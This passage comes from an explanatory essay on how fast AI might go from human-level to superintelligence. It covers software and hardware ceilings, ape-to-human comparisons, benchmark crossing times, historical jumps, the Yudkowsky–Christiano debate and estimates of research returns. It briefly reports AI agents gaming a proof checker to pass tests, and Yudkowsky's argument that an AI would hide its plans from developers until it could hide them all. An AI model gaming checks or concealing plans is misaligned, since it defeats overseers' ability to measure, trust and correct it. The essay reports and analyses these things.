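Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. They start from an estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations while a person learns, and suppose that a company uses 10^28 operations to train the first AI that can do all AI research. The person would have learned with a ten-thousandth of the computation, which suggests that AI training could become at least 10,000 times more efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden put the gap at anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

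Human learning is probably far from the most efficient kind possible. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and guess the gain from each:

| Improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 times | 300 times |
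| No biological limits on wiring and signals | 3 times | 100 times |
| More of what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 times | 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 times | 30 times |
| Faster communication between copies | 3 times | 10 times |
| All seven multiplied | about 7,000 times | about 90 trillion times |

The largest guess is based on the brain's shortage of data. According to a rule AI developers derived from a language model called Chinchilla, a model learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. A brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role, but at one piece of data per second it takes in only about a billion pieces in 30 years. It would need about 60 million years to satisfy the rule. If the rule holds for brains, a smaller brain with more experience could reach the same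 ability with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

Davidson and Houlden thought the product of the high guesses was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to ten billion. Including the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between a millionfold and 10^16-fold. Effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they translated this range into the 6 to 16 years of progress in their simulation.

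The paper describes this input as especially uncertain, because the Chinchilla rule may not apply to brains, which differ greatly from language models. Without it, the other six gains still multiply to between about 700 and 900 million, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. That assumes someone can find and combine most of these gains, and no improvement that large has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026. Even the lowest estimate of the remaining room is more than a thousand times larger than that. The comparison is imperfect, because the GPT-2 figure measures how much less training time developers need to reach an old level of ability, while the ceiling concerns how much ability they could get from a fixed amount of computation.

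The room for improvement also depends on how inefficient the first human-level AI is. If training it took 10^26 operations instead of 10^28, it would be only a hundred times less efficient than a person. Better algorithms make human-level AI arrive sooner, but they leave fewer improvements to find afterwards.

### How far chips could go

Davidson and colleagues could base their hardware estimates more on physics. They estimate that chips could improve about a hundredfold with today's kind of technology and about a millionfold before approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit of information. Computers that avoid erasing information might go further. Building more chips could multiply total computing power by 100,000 with energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of a billion if collectors in space captured all the energy the sun emits.

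If software can improve a trillionfold, as they estimate, the total possible improvement on Earth is about 10^23. At a tenfold improvement each year, reaching that limit would take 23 years. The physical limits are better founded than the guesses about learning, but they are so far away that they rule out very little.

All these figures are amounts of effective compute, and nobody knows how much intelligence they would produce. In recent years, each thousandfold increase has brought an improvement about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this continued, the trillionfold software gain would bring four more such improvements. Davidson and Houlden, drawing on an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggest that a millionfold increase might let a company whose AI researchers already match top experts run 1,000 times as many of them, each thinking four times as fast. The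 AIs' lead over the best human experts would be about three times as large as those experts' lead over the median expert. On this estimate, even the lowest ceiling leaves room for superintelligence, at least in research. But the estimate extrapolates a trend well beyond the observed range.

### Routes and obstacles above the human level

Another way to look for a ceiling is to start from the most intelligent agent that mathematics can describe. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, takes this agent to be AIXI, which co-author Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. It revises these weights as it observes the world, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent earns a higher average reward across all those environments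 when they are given the same starting weights.

No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it and do better with more computing power, but crude approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain. By this measure, there is plenty of room for intelligence above the human level, but adding computing power alone is an inefficient way to get there. The theory doesn't show where real systems would stall.

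Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe four routes to it that developers could follow at the same time: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI.

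Even if no single AI ever exceeded the human level, a group of them could. Companies could run millions of copies, which would share information much faster than people can talk. But human organisations also benefit from members with different skills, and it is an open question whether copies of one model can gain as much from working together.

The report lists seven obstacles. Five are data shortages, the cost of chips and energy, the limits of today's neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, and deliberate slowdown. The other two are less familiar and could act as ceilings.

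One is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, another of the authors. Under this hypothesis, an AI that learns mainly from human writing may be confined to human concepts. For example, a model that had read as much text as today's models, but only science from before Isaac Newton, seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If AI has to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world, its progress might slow to the pace of experimental science.

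The thought experiment gives no reason to expect AI to stop at the level people have reached. No person in Newton's day could have worked out general relativity either, and humanity needed more than two centuries to get there. New concepts may well require time and observations, for people as much as for AI. Genewein and colleagues add that groups of AI systems might go far beyond the human level even if no single system could.

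The other is the evaluation problem. Developers can only improve what they can measure, and it is hard to build a test for general abilities that no human has. In an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, so AI might also help to catch cheating on such tests. The problem is mild for work that a computer can check reliably, but in other work an AI could keep getting better at passing its tests without becoming more capable.

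### Problems that more intelligence may not solve

In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a result improves when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. These returns differ greatly between tasks, and four kinds of problem may remain hard at any level of intelligence.

Some problems are computationally hard because the work needed to solve them grows extremely fast with their size. A van that makes a round trip to 20 addresses can take about 60 quadrillion different routes, and one more address multiplies the number by 20. Perfect chess is infeasible for a similar reason. Genewein and colleagues accept that such limits apply to a superintelligence but argue that little can be inferred from them about what it could do. Most of the limits concern the worst possible case or a perfect answer. Simple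 rules of thumb usually find a route only a few per cent longer than the best one, and chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly.

Hardness matters more when an approximate answer is useless. For example, an encryption key that is almost right won't decrypt a message. A superintelligence might be unable to break a good code, though it could still trick somebody into handing over the key. For many other problems, nobody knows how good the best shortcut is, and the only way to find out may be to look for it. So theory can't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or make fusion power work.

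In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Once a forecaster's model of the atmosphere was right, more intelligence would improve the forecast very little without better measurements.

Missing data also limits predictions about people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that human performance in fields such as forecasting is already near the limit. An example shows how this could be true. Suppose the available evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, and forecasters are penalized by the square of their error. The ideal forecaster says 70% and averages a penalty of 0.21. One who says 60% averages 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50%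 averages 0.25. Chance accounts for 0.21 of the penalty in each case, and greater intelligence can't reduce that part.

But the limit depends on how much evidence a forecaster has. An AI that had read every local newspaper might find good reason to put the chance at 90%, and the ideal penalty would fall to 0.09. Small advantages can also add up, as they do for a trader who is slightly better than the market on a million trades. Researchers can test the claim by comparing AI with the best human forecasters and persuaders. The claim matters most for how easily AI could overpower society, because an AI that couldn't predict or persuade much better than skilled people would have fewer ways to do it. It matters little for chip design or programming, where chance plays a much smaller part.

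Finally, some experiments take a fixed time. A trial of whether patients survive for five years takes five years. If a project needs eight years of thinking and two of waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times as fast. A more intelligent researcher might shorten the wait by choosing better experiments, running them side by side or replacing some with simulations. Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations of organisms, economies or societies can be precise enough. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so more or faster chips can shorten many of them.

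### Smarter systems or more copies

The value of greater intelligence also depends on whether many weaker AI systems could do the same work. Cunningham and colleagues represent the research labour of AI systems as C^γ × K, where C is the systems' capability, K is the computing power that runs them, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how much capability matters relative to computing power. They define C as e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Each additional ECI point therefore multiplies C by e, or about 2.72.

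They infer from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, published by Epoch AI, that γ is about 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point then multiplies the amount of labour by e^γ, or 1.16 to 1.35, so a company would gain as much by running 16% to 35% more copies of its old model. The effect compounds over larger gaps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and about 120 copies of the older one.

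Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that each doubling of effective compute raises the index by about 4.5 points. Using a doubling of algorithmic efficiency to train a better model would therefore be as useful as having two to four times as many copies. Davidson and Houlden got a similar result from other evidence. They estimated about three times as many copies from small machine-learning experiments and almost six from studies of human productivity, and settled on four. In Ord's model, AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter, so each doubling of efficiency only doubles the workforce. That would be about right if γ is 0.15 but too low if it is 0.3.

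The estimate of γ is weak. The 2023 study predates several generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues had to divide results from two studies that used different tasks and models. The formula also assumes that capability and copies trade off at the same rate for every kind of work. A hundred attempts at a program are useful if a test can pick out the one that works, but a hundred proposals for a research direction are less useful, because the best idea may not be among them, or may go unrecognised if it is. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models soon stop improving when given more computing power per answer, so extra quantity already fails to replace quality on some tasks. If, as Tadepalli argues, no number of weak researchers can equal the best ones, no value of γ would describe the difference.

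### Which limits affect the speed

The ceiling on software affects the speed of takeoff only if progress slows well before reaching it. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the return to research has halved by the time software has made half of its possible doublings. They acknowledge that the return might collapse much earlier, perhaps because further gains require enormous experiments, or might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. So even if we knew the ceiling exactly, the speed of takeoff would still be uncertain.

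Waiting times directly limit the speed of a takeoff. Davidson and colleagues suggest a theoretical maximum at which effective compute doubles about once a day, 100 times the recent rate. At that pace, the trillionfold software gain would take 40 days. Developers can test some changes to a finished model within a day, and fruit flies, whose brains are in effect small computers, can double their numbers in days. Davidson and colleagues don't predict growth that fast. They consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months. AI could shorten these delays, so today's waiting times limit the later stages of a takeoff less than its start.

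Landauer's limit and the energy supply constrain only how capable AI could eventually become, and they probably leave room for superintelligence. Chaos and missing data restrict what an AI can achieve in particular fields, however intelligent it becomes. Worst-case hardness doesn't help predict either how fast AI will improve or how capable it could become. The abstraction barrier, so far only a hypothesis, could limit both by capping individual systems or by tying their progress to physical experiments.

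## Comparisons with brains, games and past technologies

Theoretical limits are little help in estimating how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI, so writers on both sides have turned to past cases in which intelligence or a technology advanced greatly, such as the evolution of the human brain and the first transatlantic flight.

### From apes to humans

Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same parts, but the human brain is about three times as large. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky argues from the fossil record that improving a brain did not get much harder as brains got better. The passage from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus* took roughly two million years, and so did the passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each gain had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before,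 the second passage would have taken ten times as long as the first. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans suggests that a modest change to an AI could have a very large effect. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model three times as large needs three times as much data, so training it takes about nine times as much computing power. If chimpanzees and humans differed only in brain size, AI developers would make the equivalent jump in about a year, given the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute.

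The equal intervals are weaker evidence than they look, because people can only study the question on a planet where evolution succeeded. Suppose that several steps towards human intelligence are each so improbable that almost no planet completes them all. On the few planets that do so before becoming uninhabitable, the steps will on average be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. Even spacing could therefore mean that the steps were easy or that our ancestors were very lucky.

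The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, objected that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for technical skill. Technical skill changed as a by-product, so it could leap while the traits under selection changed slowly. Companies select AI systems directly for usefulness, and would probably make weaker systems useful long before they reached human level. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were general enough for it, after fairly few genetic changes. He concluded that some designs gain very wide competence from a small addition. But he allowed that systems trained with current methods, which learn huge numbers of shallower patterns, might improve more smoothly.

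The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mostly to culture, because learning from one another lets each generation inherit more knowledge than anyone could work out alone. He describes experiments in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. He also describes European explorers who starved because they didn't know how to find and prepare food in places where local people had lived for thousands of years.

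If Henrich is right, much of the gap between apes and humans comes from knowledge that people built up over thousands of generations. AI has already absorbed a large part of what people have written down, so we shouldn't expect it to gain that much again from reading. It would have to make its own discoveries, some of which need experiments, and learn the skills that people teach by showing rather than writing.

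A fast takeoff is still possible on this account. Culture grows faster when more minds are connected and less is forgotten, so the large groups of cooperating AI systems that Genewein and colleagues describe could cause the acceleration.

The two explanations may also be hard to separate. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher Connor Leahy said that our ancestors became more social because they were more intelligent, and more intelligent because they were more social. A small change in the brain may have let them start accumulating culture, which then favoured better brains. Evolution proves that a brain three times as large can go with vastly greater abilities. But it is a single case, and we can't infer from it whether AI developers will meet a similar step or how long they would take to get past it.

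### How wide the human range is

Another argument starts from how alike human brains are. On a scale running from a mouse to a superintelligence, the least and most gifted people might therefore sit very close together, so an AI that had taken decades to reach the bottom of the human range could pass the top within months. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* calls this argument really convincing at first, but then presents contrary data on games collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

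The records are best for chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a beginner's rating as about 800 and the highest human rating as Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The first complete chess program played at roughly beginner level in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so crossing the human range took about 49 years. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program has the higher rating. The starting level is uncertain because it comes from a graph with no stated source.

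Over those 49 years the best programs gained about 43 points a year. They then gained about 47 points a year, reaching a top rating of 3558 by July 2020. Human and computer ratings are only loosely comparable, but the programs seem to have passed the best humans without speeding up or slowing down much. Chess programs don't design their successors, so they had no feedback loop that could have sped them up.

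In the board game Go, programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the top-ranked player. Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs had passed beginners by 1987. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017, after mostly gradual progress that ended with a large leap. AI Impacts (2020) gives about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level. In ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, AI took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that nobody can calculate a crossing time for some other tasks because developers tested their programs only against experts.

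The human range is therefore wide in at least some activities. But the time programs take to cross it depends on how fast they improve as well as how wide it is. Small teams with slow computers wrote most of the early game programs. In 2021 Christiano suggested that AlphaGo's leap would look less surprising if one allowed for the move from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. With more money and faster growth in computing power, AI might cross an equally wide range much faster.

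Scores on two recent tests have risen much faster. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best AI score was about 5% in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and that Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50.

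The other test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People have solved all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). Less than six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Only the lower score is a fair measure of progress since March, and the gap between the two shows that the surrounding software can matter a great deal.

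These scores don't give crossing times like those for chess. Most people would solve none of the Tier 4 problems, so an AI that solved 5% was already ahead of them, and the test measured only the top of the human range. On ARC-AGI-3, AI scores started far below an ordinary person's. Percentages can also make steady progress look sudden. If the questions in a hard exam are about equally difficult, a student who improves by the same amount each year may fail nearly all of them for several years, then answer most of them correctly a year or two later. This is less of a problem for an index that combines many tests, such as the ECI.

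Saturating a test means solving nearly all the problems on it, which is a lower bar than surpassing humans across a field. In chess the two are almost the same, because winning games is the whole activity. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent concepts that make old problems easier, and this work can't be graded against an answer key. AI might be excellent or poor at it while scoring 97.6% on Tier 4. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level AI. The recent scores are still good evidence against assuming that AI needs decades to cross the human range, as it did in chess.

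### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked at technologies other than AI and measured how many years ahead of its earlier trend each advance came. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five and was 95 years ahead of the trend.

One study examined 38 historical trends in about 21 areas. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years, but many of these stood out only because the data were sparse or noisy. Ten events caused jumps of more than a century that clearly broke with an established trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. On average, such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

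The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten events come from three related measures of how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic. A margin of error calculated from 38 trends would therefore make the figure look more precise than it is.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how steady progress can cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. Planes got faster every year, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots first flew across without stopping in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest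 liner. Ballistic missiles are a clearer example, because a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first one with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend and measure used. The steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the naval data better. It also ran at a loss for years. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. An AI could similarly leap ahead on one benchmark with little change in what it can do for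 a given cost.

A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a jump in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in the rate of progress a quick observation that needs checking.

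AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none from AlexNet, the neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, though the trend before AlexNet covered only two years. These findings offer limited reassurance, because if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a jump of two years' progress would multiply it by 100 and still be too small for AI Impacts to count. Even if AI has kept close to its past trend, that trend may be too steep for governments to keep up with.

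### Smooth acceleration or a threshold

Christiano expects the world to see a takeoff coming. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. He thinks an AI slightly weaker than an extremely powerful one would already transform the economy. As a test, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even his "slow takeoff" would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a faster takeoff about one chance in three.

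In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker system would nearly always come first, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost good enough but produced very little power. Humans have reached the Moon, but chimpanzees, their close relatives, have not travelled even a tenth of the way. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its developers would have a reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting. Yudkowsky also expected laws and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so economic output might follow its old trend until the world suddenly changed.

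Christiano replied that if AI has been getting twice as useful about once a year, it will still be improving at about that pace when it first contributes as much to AI research as people do. The next doubling should therefore take around a year, not a few weeks. If AI could double its abilities in seconds, it would have overtaken human researchers earlier, when it was weaker. He made an exception for the case where people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and later changed their minds, because all the delayed gains could then arrive together. Companies already use AI heavily in their research, which makes a large backlog less likely, though a long ban followed by a sudden repeal could still create one.

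So far, each of them has been partly right. AI coding tools went from nearly useless to very useful through many intermediate versions, much as Christiano predicted. But AI now does a large part of AI research while the world economy grows at about its usual rate. If superintelligence arrived within the next few years, the economy might not have time to complete a four-year doubling first. Technical progress can be smooth while its effect on society is abrupt, because the effect depends on when AI becomes good enough to do a whole job and when people allow it to.

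Yudkowsky and Christiano each chose analogies that suited their side. Yudkowsky cited nuclear fission, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo as examples of sudden jumps. Christiano compared AI with industries in which many companies have already spent heavily, leaving few cheap breakthroughs for a newcomer. One good example is enough to refute the claim that jumps never happen, but estimating how likely a jump is would take a large set of similar cases, chosen without knowing how they turned out. Nobody has such a set for human-level AI.

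### One system or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected an even more gradual change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought AI would develop like farming or industry, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention helps with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky's reconstruction of the argument, which Hanson had not confirmed, is that a single AI would add very little to the work of more than seven billion people, so the wider economy would still drive most AI progress even after machines reached human level.

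This argument is strongest if every task needs its own tools and knowledge, because an AI developer would then have to master law, medicine and engineering separately. General-purpose models have weakened it, because companies train one model on text from almost every field, and a better version usually improves at many tasks at once. For this reason, Yudkowsky saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence against Hanson. The comparison between one AI and billions of people is also misleading, since a company with enough chips can run millions of copies.

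Hanson's view of where progress comes from has held up better. General-purpose models depend on decades of advances in chipmaking, text written by millions of people, and methods that spread between laboratories. Several companies now have models of similar strength, and none is far ahead. A breakthrough at one company could therefore improve AI at many kinds of work within months, but further progress that needed more chips would have to wait for new factories and power stations.

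## Historical records: how research effort turns into better software

In the simplest growth models, progress accelerates if r, the return to research, is above 1. Researchers estimate r from historical records by dividing the growth rate of a field's results by the growth rate of its research effort. For example, if a program becomes four times as efficient while its developers double their research effort, efficiency has doubled twice and effort once, so r is 2.

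The division gives the right answer only if both quantities have grown at steady rates for a long time. If a company stops hiring, its programmers still improve the software, and dividing by zero growth in effort gives an infinite r. If it hires ten times as many people in one month, effort rises immediately but the results take years to appear, so the estimate of r is far too low.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with the progress it produced in the US economy as a whole and in computer chips, farming, medicine and individual firms. In every case, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but by the end they needed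 more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

### Why falling productivity does not settle the question

Thorstad treats this pattern as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, a self-improving AI has to do more and more work for each gain, and its progress should slow even if it starts fast. Chipmaking looks like a clear example, since it took an ever larger workforce to keep chips improving at a steady pace.

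This argument is incomplete because a better AI also enlarges the research workforce, whereas a better chip doesn't produce more chip engineers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers because ideas have become harder to find, the two researchers still finish it in only 1.5 months. Progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the one before.

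By this standard, the returns in chipmaking were high. Over four decades of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, which makes r nearly 5. Forethought cites similar estimates from Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though it warns that these may be somewhat too high. Chipmaking is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its r is far above 1. If AI and robots could do all the work of designing and making chips, returns that high would easily sustain an acceleration in the simple model.

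Estimates of r for the US economy are much lower. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data Bloom and colleagues had used. From 1948 to 2014, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives about 0.32. With r at 0.3, doubling productivity takes about ten times as much research effort. With returns that low, a feedback loop in AI would fade quickly. Thorstad's argument would therefore hold if AI research resembled the economy as a whole, but not if it resembled chipmaking.

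The figure for the economy is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort affects productivity and could not rule out that it has no effect. If it had none, chance would still produce a link this strong about 13% of the time. Few people doubt that research raises productivity, so the problem may be a poor measure of effort. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They also wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they didn't know how to count all the research behind the electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that lowered it.

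### Estimates of r for software

Researchers at Epoch AI have applied the method to several kinds of software, using the number of researchers in each field as the measure of effort. Forethought reports these central estimates:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Programs that look for yes-or-no choices satisfying a list of conditions | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
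| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, used to plan with limited resources | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. If AI did all the research and doubling the workforce doubled the pace, each doubling of efficiency would take a third less time than the last with an r of 2.4, and about 19% longer with an r of 0.8.

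Estimating such a number for chess software takes a lot of judgement. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated since 2013. They converted its Elo ratings into a measure of efficiency by using the program's measured gains from running on faster computers. By their formula, about 99 extra Elo points correspond to a doubling of efficiency. In 2020, the developers added a neural network and efficiency leapt. The 11-year record is too short to tell whether such leaps are typical of research or whether this one was a lucky find that won't recur. Erdil and colleagues developed statistical models that allow for leaps, but found that the estimates depend heavily on how a model treats random variation.

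They also had to decide whose effort to count. A narrow count includes only people working on the best chess programs, while a broad count includes everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a handful of people, and faster growth in effort means a lower r.

Forethought also makes a rough estimate of r for algorithms of every kind. In a study of many families of algorithms, the median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. US programming employment and the number of computer science degrees both grew by around 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this estimate. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and nearly half of the families barely improved, so a slightly different selection could have put the median gain, and therefore r, close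 to zero.

Forethought then argues that the estimates for AI are too low. They measure only how efficiently developers train a system, but developers also improve finished systems with further training, better instructions and software tools. The two kinds of gain multiply, so a training method that needs half as much computing power, combined with tools that make the model twice as useful, gives a fourfold improvement. Forethought raises r by up to a factor of two for improvements to finished systems, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. The result is a range of about 1 to 4, so Forethought thinks r is probably above 1 now.

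All of these gains came while researchers' computing power was growing, and a software-only explosion would not have that growth. Forethought therefore cuts its range to about 0.5 to 2. It considers an explosion at least decently likely on these numbers but says nobody can be confident either way. The median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation is within this range.

The starting numbers come from data, but the two upward adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine the result. Without them, halving r to allow for fixed computing power would lower the value for image recognition from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would gradually slow.

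### How fast AI algorithms improve

Researchers disagree even about how fast the software behind language models has improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at about threefold for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5-fold for all stages of development together, and Ho (2026) estimated tenfold. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. That month, a researcher at MIRI put catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

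The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. A figure for pretraining leaves out later training, which has become much more important since companies began to teach models to reason step by step. Gains also vary with the size of the training run. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found yearly pretraining gains of about 1.5-fold for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

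Catch-up progress is how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Suppose one company uses 1,000 units of computing power to train the first model that passes a difficult exam, and a year later another company does it with 20. The second company used one-fiftieth as much, but it knew the goal was achievable and could train its model on the answers of stronger models. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so catch-up progress probably overstates how fast the best AI would improve itself, though it shows how soon many people could afford to run a given level of AI.

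The results also vary with the task and the period. According to Forethought, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For the video game Dota, the computing power needed halved every 25 days for a short time. Nobody should expect that rate to last, since a full year of it would bring a gain of about 25,000-fold. A brief burst of progress on one task is therefore weak evidence of the average rate.

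Better data could narrow the range, but since 2024 AI companies have published little about the computing power behind their models. Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining from 2012 to 2023 draws on more data than the other studies of AI algorithms that Forethought reviews, yet its 95% confidence interval is still roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

r depends heavily on the choice of estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure. They measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year, so they estimate that effort has too, which makes r about 1. The tenfold figure would make it about 2.1. But companies now use far more AI in their research than they did a few years ago, so effort may be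 growing more than threefold a year, which would lower r.

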